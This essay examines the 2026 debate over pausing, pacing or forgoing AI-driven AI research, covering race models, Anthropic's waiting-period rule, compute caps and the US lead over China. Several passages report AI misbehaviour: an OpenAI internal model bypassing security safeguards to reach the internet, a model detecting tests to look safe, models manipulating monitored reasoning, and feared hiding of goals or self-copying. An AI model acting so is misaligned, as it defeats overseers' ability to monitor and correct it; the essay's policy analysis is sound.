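Clune goes further, calling self-improving AI inevitable, and concludes that the best he can do is help make it safe. But something isn't inevitable just because several companies can build it, especially when each company cites the others as its reason for doing so. Pachocki writes that OpenAI pursues recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier, but he stresses that he is not endorsing a great acceleration as the right collective choice for researchers. If every leading company reasons this way, the expectation that the others will continue helps cause them to continue.

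How circular the reasoning is depends on what the rivals want. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a two-player race model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model's variables are the gap in capability between the players, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and the uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Both players pause for some values and race for others. In a situation called Trust, both would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will continue. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the other player races to catch up.

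Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company in the Trust situation values a joint pause at 3, racing while its rival pauses at 2, a race by both at 1, and pausing alone at 0. If the rival will pause with probability *q*, then pausing is worth 3*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q*, so pausing is better whenever *q* is above one half. The claim that others will never stop is self-fulfilling here, because companies that believe it set *q* low and therefore race. In Subversion, the laggard gains by sprinting whatever anyone says, so the leader is right to expect that it won't pause.

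The statements of the leading American companies fit Trust better. Anthropic expects that it would pause if others verifiably did, and Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace. Karnofsky thinks the wider field is different, and that some companies not far behind the frontier, which he declines to name, would treat any lone pause as an opportunity. The charge of circularity is therefore stronger when the leaders cite one another than when they cite followers who want to take their place. But even a follower's behaviour can change. In the Leuven model, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, while restricting its supply of chips does not end it.

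Developers also influence how willing governments are to act. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader argued that Amodei could help create the political will for a pause by saying publicly that a pause was possible and desirable. Karnofsky told another commenter that he had seen roughly no appetite for regulation aimed at slowing AI immediately. At least some lawmakers now support it. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until federal rules exist, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

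### What a lone pause would achieve

In June Anthropic wrote that a single company could pause immediately, but that this would only change who is in the lead and would not create the "wider deliberative process" that is missing. The 2023 forum post *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* had already raised doubts about partial pauses. It argued that a global, lasting and enforced pause could significantly reduce the risk, but that the effects of a pause in the West alone would be more ambiguous if production of new computing hardware continued. Chips would accumulate during the pause and be available to whoever trained the next large model.

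Karnofsky doubts that a lone pause would do good by alarming other companies and governments into acting, because of a "grey zone" in which a company can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stricter protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused in this zone could not prove that it had needed to, and Karnofsky expects most observers would think it was raising a false alarm. He leaves open that a pause to sound the alarm might be right in other circumstances.

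Even if no other company joins the leader in pausing, the pause delays progress somewhat. If the leader is three months ahead when it stops, the frontier does not advance until the next company catches up three months later. That is about twice as long as Anthropic's announced six-week delay to its next model, which Amodei calls "very substantial". If six weeks matters a great deal, it's hard to argue that three months hardly matters. A defender of continuing with safeguards can answer that the leader gains those months only once and gives up its influence over everything that follows, whereas a short delay lets it stay competitive.

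Anthropic's delay also counts against one of Karnofsky's predictions. He wrote in February that he did not believe any frontier company would unilaterally pause or slow significantly because of a policy like Anthropic's. Anthropic has since held back a model without waiting for its rivals, although its policy did not require this. Companies evidently have options between carrying on as before and dropping out.

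A joint pause would avoid the problem of pausing alone, but somebody has to organise it. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) argues that verifying a pause would be easier than getting rivals to commit to it. The paper draws on first-hand experience of promoting a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, where the hard part was getting rival states to commit. When Anthropic raised the idea of a verified pause in June, five other developers did not immediately respond to questions about joining, according to Dawn (2026).

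### How much depends on how developers do the work

Amodei argues that people can make the risks of AI "very small" with the right choices, and that the chance of disaster is therefore not fixed. Whether a model helps someone build a weapon depends on its safeguards and on how the developer tests them. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can understand its internal workings, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong.

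There is good evidence that care makes a difference. Karnofsky describes how a published goal led Anthropic to build stronger defences against jailbreaks. Researchers developed classifiers to catch dangerous requests. Other teams added the classifiers to products and dealt with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partner companies had to run the same protections. He believes that little of this would have happened without that goal, because the work needed help from many people who had other priorities.

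Evidence that care can make the risk small is much weaker. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects. But he says Amodei does not explain why he thinks Anthropic can build far more capable systems safely, or why the company would realise if it could not. Karnofsky is also less confident than Amodei. He is very uncertain about the danger from superintelligent systems that seek power, and sees a real chance that developers will end up with only an educated guess about it. Some of the risks may not appear until the systems are highly advanced.

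The argument that careful developers should continue building AI depends on the claim that others will build it anyway. Suppose careless development carried a 20% chance of catastrophe and careful development 10%. Care would halve the risk, but a 10% chance would still be a strong reason not to build the technology at all. The lower risk supports continuing only if someone else would otherwise build it carelessly, with a 20% chance of catastrophe.

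Amodei replies that developers learn how to be careful by studying capable models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted in Common Dreams, doubt that researchers can learn enough this way. They argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model may pose in future, so judging models one at a time could let companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

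Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a legitimate process would first ask the public whether to build such a technology, and that Amodei, more than almost anyone, has made that decision for everybody else. Amodei has written that society must have a say in how people use AI and that democratic governments should help set its pace. That doesn't answer the objection, since both concern what happens after the decision to build.

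### Using AI to make AI safe

OpenAI's best examples of safety tools came out of general AI research. Pachocki cites reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to guide its training and was key to the early AI assistants. He also cites chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a monitor reads the intermediate steps a reasoning model writes before it answers and checks them for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards only the result and ignores the written steps, the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in them. Nobody could have used this method before reasoning models existed. Pachocki also thinks that, without help from more powerful AI, researchers are unlikely to find a satisfactory theory soon of how models generalise to new situations.

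Clune makes a similar point about self-improving algorithms. He and his colleagues have used open-ended search, in which a program keeps generating new and varied attempts, to find surprising abilities and failures in frontier models so that developers can fix them. One such method, Rainbow Teaming, generates many different prompts designed to make a model misbehave. These methods are well suited to finding failures that show up in a model's answers, but they would have more trouble with a model that behaved well whenever it suspected it was being tested.

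The weakness of this part of the case is that the same research also makes models more capable, so safety improves only if safeguards advance faster than the danger. Pachocki concedes that they may not. Progress in AI made chain-of-thought monitoring possible, but he reports that OpenAI can rely on it less and less, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and partly because they can now do more without writing it out. In a November statement, which Zvi's *Being Against Handoverism* reproduces in full, Amodei calls AI an incredibly valuable tool for alignment research but says that people must use it with caution because they may not be able to trust its work.

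Pachocki believes the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is defence. Models are becoming better than people at breaking into computer systems, and he sees a "narrow window" in which to use the best models to secure critical systems first. Later, defenders may need powerful aligned AI to stop rogue agents in real time and to invent protections against threats such as engineered pathogens. This is a reason for defenders to stay ahead of attackers, but much less of a reason for developers to advance the frontier together, since some attackers will also be using the next generation of models. Pachocki warns that defence must not become an excuse for recklessness.

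### The Race to the Top

Amodei calls his theory of Anthropic's influence the "Race to the Top". He means that a company can show that responsible practices are compatible with success, and that competition will then push other companies to adopt them. This is different from a race to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Rivals can copy the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and its risk analyses help the public oversee the industry.

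Recruitment adds to the pressure. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Zvi likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear.

The best recent example of a safeguard spreading quickly from one company to another comes from September, when Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its own employees. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman responded that OpenAI would do the same, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Musk did not commit xAI to anything. According to Zvi, the companies have since let evaluators in but have not shown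 them everything that an employee can see, partly to protect their intellectual property.

If rivals copy Anthropic's good practices, they may also copy its retreats, such as its February decision to drop its pledge of restraint. Karnofsky considered whether that decision would start a race to the bottom, and thought an openly explained change would do less harm than one made at the last moment. He hopes other companies will adopt similar policies.

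A company has to stay near the front to have much influence, but Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Zvi argues that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even the best practices are badly inadequate. He adds that a company can lead on safety from second place. Amodei partly agrees, writing that the Race to the Top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. This supports keeping a careful company close to the frontier, but it greatly weakens the case for having one push the frontier forward.

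The history can be read either way. *Was Anthropic that strategically incompetent*, a forum post, judges the plan a failure. It says Anthropic had committed not to advance the frontier of capabilities and kept that commitment until Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalls that many Anthropic employees disputed that the company had broken any such promise. But the forum post also notes that Musk founded xAI before Anthropic had released its first Claude model, so at least one competitor entered the race without being provoked by a Claude release. The argument depends on whether Anthropic's example has reduced the risk by more than its speed has increased it. Amodei says the company's record supports his strategy, but he offers no estimate of this.

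### If everyone could stop

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. The first reason applies only to a pause that leaves those states out, while the other two would apply even if every developer in the world stopped together. Zvi therefore wants Amodei to answer the writer Scott Alexander's question about whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. Anthropic's June report addresses the narrower question of a temporary slowdown or pause, and says it would be good for the world to have that option.

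Clune puts the most weight on the benefits. He hopes superintelligence could cure all diseases, create abundance and end the destruction of ecosystems, and he believes these gains are more likely than not to outweigh the risks. They are a strong objection to a permanent ban but a weaker one to a delay, which would only postpone most of them. A delay can still do harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

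Suppose a year's delay gives up benefits worth *B* and lowers the probability of a catastrophe that would cause losses of *L* by Δ*p*. The delay is worthwhile if Δ*p* × *L* is greater than *B*. Neither Clune nor Amodei estimates any of these quantities. But Amodei believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, which implies a large Δ*p* and makes it harder for him to call every pause undesirable.

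### What would make a developer stop

Amodei writes that if Anthropic came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop", but he does not say what evidence would change his mind. The case for continuing depends on this promise to stop, because without it the same argument would justify continuing regardless of the evidence.

Karnofsky's grey zone, a period of ambiguous evidence that he thinks could be very long, makes the omission more serious. He uses this period as a reason not to pause alone. But a company that waits until it believes safety is impossible will keep going through the whole period, which is a reason to expect that its promise to stop will seldom take effect.

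Karnofsky argues against fixing the conditions in advance. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed certain thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause alone, and he felt enormous pressure on the company to conclude that its models had not crossed them. GovAI describes the same perverse incentive. Without an automatic penalty, Karnofsky argues, the company can assess its models more honestly and respond to the situation it is in. Critics in the comments replied that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. They and Karnofsky can both be right, because honest findings are more useful than distorted ones but protect people only if they lead to action.

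Pachocki writes that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", which leaves the same gap. To close it, he favours mandatory standards enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies, so that companies no longer make the decision themselves.

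## The case for slowing the research

Some people would let AI keep helping to build AI, but only at a limited speed. They worry that if each model helps to build its successor within weeks or days, people may have no time to study it and fix its faults before the next one is built.

The usual word for such a limit is pacing. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use it to mean moderating when developers in one country, or across the world, build AI above a specified level of capability. They work at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car, at least until the driver can turn it off (quoted by Zvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*).

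### From the employees' letter to a speed limit

In June 2026, Anthropic raised the idea of a verified pause, loosely modelled on the arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, Scientific American reported. The idea won wide support inside AI companies a month later. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduced the text a day later, when the letter had 1,224 signatures and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

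The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people can understand or control. They argued that society might need more time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

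The signers were asking for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. Zvi thinks so many people signed because they didn't have to agree that the time to slow down had come, or on how severe the risks were. Fortune found the language careful and slightly vague, and linked it to events in Washington. The Trump administration had spent two months restricting frontier models with few rules, and Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls. The government could evidently hold back a particular model, but the signers wanted a way to set the pace of the whole field.

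Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A letter cannot change those incentives, but each company can learn from it that people at its rivals also want a way out of the dilemma.

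On 12 September, Amodei proposed a three-step plan. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators. Second, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI. Third, the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. He did not settle how fast was too fast until his second essay, on 30 November, where he made a speed limit one of five principles for a federal law. The other four covered risk assessment, testing, evaluators and the pacing of the frontier as a whole.

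Amodei wants the speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor alone. He thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that no company should attempt it. A ban on all AI assistance would be far too broad, because developers have used models for years for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. He therefore proposes restricting when a new model may start doing AI research rather than what kind of research it may do.

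### What the waiting period forbids

A waiting period is a fixed time after training during which a new frontier model may not be used to make future models more capable. Amodei described two versions on 30 November. Anthropic adopted the shorter one as an experiment, and Amodei wants Congress to impose the longer one on every frontier developer. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) includes both descriptions.

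| | Anthropic's own rule | Proposed federal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 days after training | Perhaps 60 to 90 days at first; a qualified agency could increase it substantially |
| Models covered | Each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" | A frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" |
| Forbidden use | Research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models | Enhancing the capabilities of future frontier models |
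| Status | A voluntary experiment | A proposal without a bill or a sponsor |

Anthropic exempts alignment, security and safety work from its rule, so a new model can start on those at once. Older models can continue all kinds of research. The rule also covers only Anthropic's use of the new model in its own research, and its wording would not stop the company from selling the model during the 14 days.

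Amodei compares the waiting period to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Control rods limit a nuclear chain reaction by absorbing some of the neutrons that sustain it. In automated research, each better model speeds up work on the next. A compulsory wait between models slows this loop, and the wait does not get shorter as the research gets faster.

Amodei said Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*. He argued that even a short delay keeps a new model from being used immediately to develop the next generation. Häggström, who thinks developers should stop altogether, objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors must do the same.

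### The arithmetic of waiting

An invented example shows how the rule would work. Suppose researchers without AI need 120 days to produce a new generation of models. AI multiplies the speed of research by *s*, and the developer then waits *w* days before using the new model. If all research stops during the wait, the cycle lasts 120/*s* + *w* days.

| Speed of research | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
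|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast (*s* = 2) | 60 days | 74 days | 120 days | 150 days |
| Ten times as fast (*s* = 10) | 12 days | 26 days | 72 days | 102 days |

The same wait slows research proportionally more as research accelerates. If a research cycle took 120 days before AI sped it up, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by less than a quarter when research is twice as fast, but more than doubles it when research is ten times as fast. At double speed, a 60-day wait brings the cycle back to 120 days, which cancels the entire speedup from AI.

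A wait between generations would limit how many a developer could produce in a year, however fast research became. The limit would be about 26 with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait, and four with a 90-day wait. People working without AI would produce about three a year, so the 14-day wait is a very loose limit and would mainly guard against an extreme acceleration.

Even a small slowdown could help safety work. In the example, at ten times normal speed, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model off capability research for 14 of every 26 days, and a 60-day wait would do so for 60 of every 72. During that time the model could still search for security flaws or help with alignment. The benefit would depend on how much computing power the developer gave to such work. Anthropic has given it a small share.

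Limiting the number of generations does not limit how much better each one can be. A developer allowed only six generations a year could put more ideas and computing power into each.

### If older models keep working

Research would continue during the wait, because the developer could still use its previous models. Suppose the older model multiplies research speed by *r*, which is less than *s*. During the wait it completes *w* × *r* days' worth of research, and the new model does the rest. The cycle then lasts 120/*s* + *w*(1 − *r*/*s*) days, unless the older model finishes the research before the wait ends.

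If a research cycle takes 120 days without AI help, a new model that doubles research speed would finish it in 60. Waiting 60 days before using that model would stretch the cycle back to 120 days if research stopped during the wait. But if researchers spend the wait using an older model that multiplies their speed by 1.5, they complete 90 days' worth of work. The new model then does the remaining 30 days' worth in 15 days, so the cycle lasts 75 days, and the wait adds 15 days to the cycle instead of 60.

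At higher research speeds, the rule no longer even limits the developer to six generations a year. If the older model multiplies research speed by eight, it finishes the 120 days' worth of work in 15 days, and the next generation arrives before its predecessor's waiting period ends. The rule still slows progress, because each improvement enters the research late.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, which simulates how AI might progress once it automates its own development. They estimated that a 60-day wait before using each new AI model would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the delays add up over successive generations. It is still modest because research continues with the best model already in use, which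 is only slightly behind the new one.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports similar results. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14 days, if applied throughout the takeoff, would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. Lifland stresses that these estimates are highly uncertain. Both his estimates and Gould and Bostock's come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

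In a simpler calculation, Häggström supposes that six more generations separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the point at which Anthropic could no longer stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days. This is more than twice Gould and Bostock's estimate because he assumes, generously to Amodei, that all progress stops during each wait. He still considers 84 days hopelessly inadequate.

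The wait may also overlap with testing that a developer would do anyway. If Anthropic would spend ten days testing a model before letting it do research, the 14-day rule adds only four days, while a 60-day rule adds 50. Some overlap is likely, since Anthropic had already delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model before it announced the rule.

Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hopes to gain. He did present the 14 days as a first step and the 60 to 90 days as a starting point that an agency could extend. But the modelling shows that an agency would have to extend the wait a great deal to reach his target.

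### The pauses and delays of 2026

Both companies slowed some of their work during 2026, though no law required it. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how OpenAI, after restricting Astra in August, delayed its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests. That run went ahead on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and used most of the freed computing power to work on its other models.

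OpenAI's September pause came after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* OpenAI was back at the frontier by November, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

No incident prompted Anthropic's slowdown. Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment first. He said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. That pause lasts until classifiers for detecting misuse improve, according to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*.

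Anthropic made some use of the extra time. It moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others were to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The company began training sensitive models on isolated computer clusters, which makes the models harder to steal. It also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

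Anthropic continued much of its other work. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It also continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei acknowledged in a note to his essay would make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay.

Lifland's modelling suggests that delaying pretraining by six weeks while other research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, then use what they have learned when the large run begins. By this estimate, a 14-day wait that applied to every new model would postpone those capabilities by more than a single six-week delay to pretraining.

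Outsiders also have little way to check the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, as techtrenches.dev points out, and nobody outside will see pretraining begin. The one piece of evidence that the delay is real comes from Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October, in which the company disclosed that it had recently postponed pretraining a new base model by more than a month. A false statement there would have exposed the company to legal risk.

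### Can anyone apply the rule?

Someone has to decide which models a waiting period covers, and under Anthropic's experiment, Anthropic decides. In the phrase "advances the frontier of capabilities," the frontier could be Anthropic's best model or the best model anyone has. On the second reading, a new Claude that surpassed every earlier Claude but not OpenAI's best model would be exempt. The federal version has a similar gap, because "significantly greater" needs a test and a baseline.

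A developer could also avoid the rule by improving its models in small steps. Ten updates that each made a model 5% better on some measure would together make it 63% better, yet a regulator might not consider any of them significant. Lifland assumes in his estimates that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls a generous assumption. Because the wait starts "after training", it is also unclear whether a developer may use an unfinished version of the model during training.

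A different definition would close most of these gaps. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes a rule under which a developer may use only AI no more capable than what it had trained a set number of months earlier. Nobody would have to decide whether an update counted as a new model, because ten small updates and one large one would face the same limit. The regulator would still need a reliable way to compare capabilities.

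The exemption for safety work is harder to define. Anthropic's rule depends on what the research is "aimed at", and the same work can serve both safety and capability. A team might use the new model to write harder tests for dangerous behaviour, then find that the tests make good training tasks. Even if nobody intended this, the people building the next model could use what the team learned. Techtrenches.dev objects that Anthropic itself decides where safety work ends and capability work begins, although Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge this.

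One solution would be to classify work that advances both safety and capabilities as capability work, as Anthropic did when it measured its use of computing power, and to delay it. This would reduce the temptation to relabel capability projects as safety research, but it would also delay some useful safety research.

Even a clear rule needs records. Techtrenches.dev found no mention in Amodei's essay of anyone checking the 14 days, logging which jobs used the new model, or publishing such a log. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that developers log every computing job with its type, user, the model involved and the hours of chip time, and that an independent auditor check the log. They concede that determined cheating would defeat the basic version, but think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%.

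### What the time is for

A waiting period ends after a fixed number of days, whether or not anyone has made the model safer. During OpenAI's August pause, testers of its model Astra found that, about half the time, the model could detect that it was being tested, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. The testers told OpenAI, according to Rodriguez, that they could not establish whether Astra was safe, but the company released it. A longer pause would have helped only if the testers had had a method that worked.

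Anthropic's delay to pretraining lasts until the company is satisfied with its safety and security, rather than for a fixed period. Amodei would also give the government power to block models that present an unacceptable risk. Conditions like these tie the delay to a result, but someone has to judge whether a developer has met them, and that is much harder to agree on than whether 60 days have passed. Lifland supports the power to block but thinks contested judgments are unavoidable while the science of assessing risk is so immature.

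Timing is also difficult because nobody knows in advance when extra time will be most valuable. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues that pausing too early could waste the time on models from which researchers can learn little, and might leave less time for the critical period. The post recommends limits that governments can tighten or loosen as they learn more, such as caps that rise at an adjustable rate or variable taxes. An agency's power to lengthen the waiting period would provide some of this flexibility. Anthropic can also lengthen its 14-day period, but has not said what would lead it to do so.

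A slowdown can also create danger if security is poor. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, by Zvi, reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects a very powerful model held back for safety reasons to have a good chance of leaking or being stolen. A thief would not keep holding the model back. This supports Anthropic's decision to exempt security work from the slowdown and use the delay to protect its systems.

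### Limiting computing power instead

Larsen and Dean propose limiting how much computing power developers use to make models more capable. In the blog version of their proposal (2026), they give the example of a company that uses about two thirds of its computing power for this work. They would shift most of that to serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the rapid acceleration of AI by a year.

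This is several times the delay that the same group expects from a 60-to-90-day wait. A cap avoids the waiting period's main weakness because it slows all capability research, including the work that older models do. But it depends even more on separating capability work from other work, since the label on each job would determine whether the company was within its limit.

Elifland and romeo think caps are about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two, using the cap to slow research immediately and the waiting period as a more lasting, structural limit. Larsen and Dean do not think even a year is enough, and they want governments to use that time to agree on something more durable.

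### How much time the lead over China allows

In his September essay, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states, because otherwise unrestricted Chinese projects will pull ahead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that lead at six or seven months, and says it would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese developers had no American work to learn from.

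A 60-day waiting period looks acceptable by this standard, since the modelled delays are shorter than the lead. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or automated research to shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Chinese developers would also slow down, because they train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that American companies have shown to work. Holding back public releases would deprive them of this help, but Amodei's waiting period would not, because a company could still sell a model before it was allowed to use it for research.

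In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks the usual practice of measuring the US lead over China in months understates the American position. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI takes over more of the research, a country's computing power increasingly determines how many researchers it has, because more computing power lets it run more copies of its models. On this view, the United States could slow down and still be able to speed up again faster than China.

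The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for is longer than the present American lead, so his plan includes coordination with China, though Lifland thinks he relies on it too little. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than any American lead could cover, and so would probably require an international agreement.

The lead may also never seem large enough for the United States to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the country would need to be before it could do so, and none had a clear answer. Judging by their policies, she concludes, the answer is always "further". One way to get further ahead is to automate AI research faster, which is what pacing is supposed to restrain.

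## The case for forgoing the research

A waiting period helps only if people can use the time to make the next model safe, and some critics doubt that they can. These critics think no safeguard now available, including a few more weeks of study, makes it acceptable for AI to automate its own development. They want developers to give up the research until somebody has shown how to do it safely. The Future of Life Institute has argued for this view most forcefully, and a bill in the US Congress would make a version of it law.

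### Why critics think present safeguards fail

People do not understand frontier models the way engineers understand ordinary software. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains that nobody writes a model's behaviour as lines of code they could later debug. Researchers can sometimes link patterns in the numbers inside a model to particular inputs or outputs, but nobody can say with certainty why the model made a choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training.

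Control therefore depends on two other things: people's knowledge of how they made the model, since they chose its data, rewards and tests, and the time they have to examine it before building the next one.

If AI chooses the data and writes the tests for a new model, people know less about how that model came to be. They also have less time to check the work, because research speeds up as AI does more of it, a point Anthony Aguirre makes in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). People at Anthropic already read only about one in 2,000 of the transcripts that its monitoring system flags.

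Critics also fear that a mistake could not be undone, because a capable model with bad goals might hide them, copy itself beyond the company's reach, or pass those goals to the successor it helps to train. Suppose each generation has a probability *p* of containing a serious flaw that nobody catches. The chance of at least one such flaw in *n* generations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 5%, a number invented for illustration, the chance would be about 40% over ten generations. If better checking halved *p* with each generation, the chance would never reach 10%. The critics' argument therefore depends on a prediction that automation will leave people worse at checking each generation, or at least no better.

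Developers' own statements support part of this argument. Pachocki doubts that any lab can responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Aguirre claims in the same piece that most experts expect people to lose control if AI systems are allowed to build their own successors, but he cites no survey.

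The critics conclude that developers should stop until they can show the work is safe, which puts the burden of proof on the developers. Anthropic continues the research in Karnofsky's grey zone, where the evidence is ambiguous, but the critics think it should stop. Two people could disagree about whether to stop even if they agreed on every probability.

The argument is strongest against full recursive self-improvement, because people who still choose the research questions and approve the training runs keep some understanding of the work, even though automation has reduced it. Amodei also opposes full recursive self-improvement, and wrote in September that recursive self-improvement should be pursued "very carefully, if at all". Critics reply that a company can drift into it gradually. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, quoted by Common Dreams, says that Amodei's proposals would still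 let the industry "get dangerously close to the line".

### What each proposal would prohibit

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) proposes safeguards but no prohibitions. Twenty-two leaders and ministers, including the heads of government of Germany, Canada and Australia, signed the 21 September statement. They ask companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask members of the United Nations to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

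The leaders write that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, a requirement that full recursive self-improvement would arguably violate. But they do not mention AI that does AI research, and a test before public release would come after the company had already used the model internally. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the statement is not binding and sets no thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

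A week later, the Future of Life Institute asked for more. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), by the institute's policy director, Mark Brakel, calls on countries to press companies to "immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement" until research has made it safe, a demand he credits to Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief. Brakel also wants governments to invest in hardware verification, technology that could let the United States and China check each other's compliance with a future deal. He asks for a limit, not a ban, and does not specify how strict it should be or what would show that the research had succeeded.

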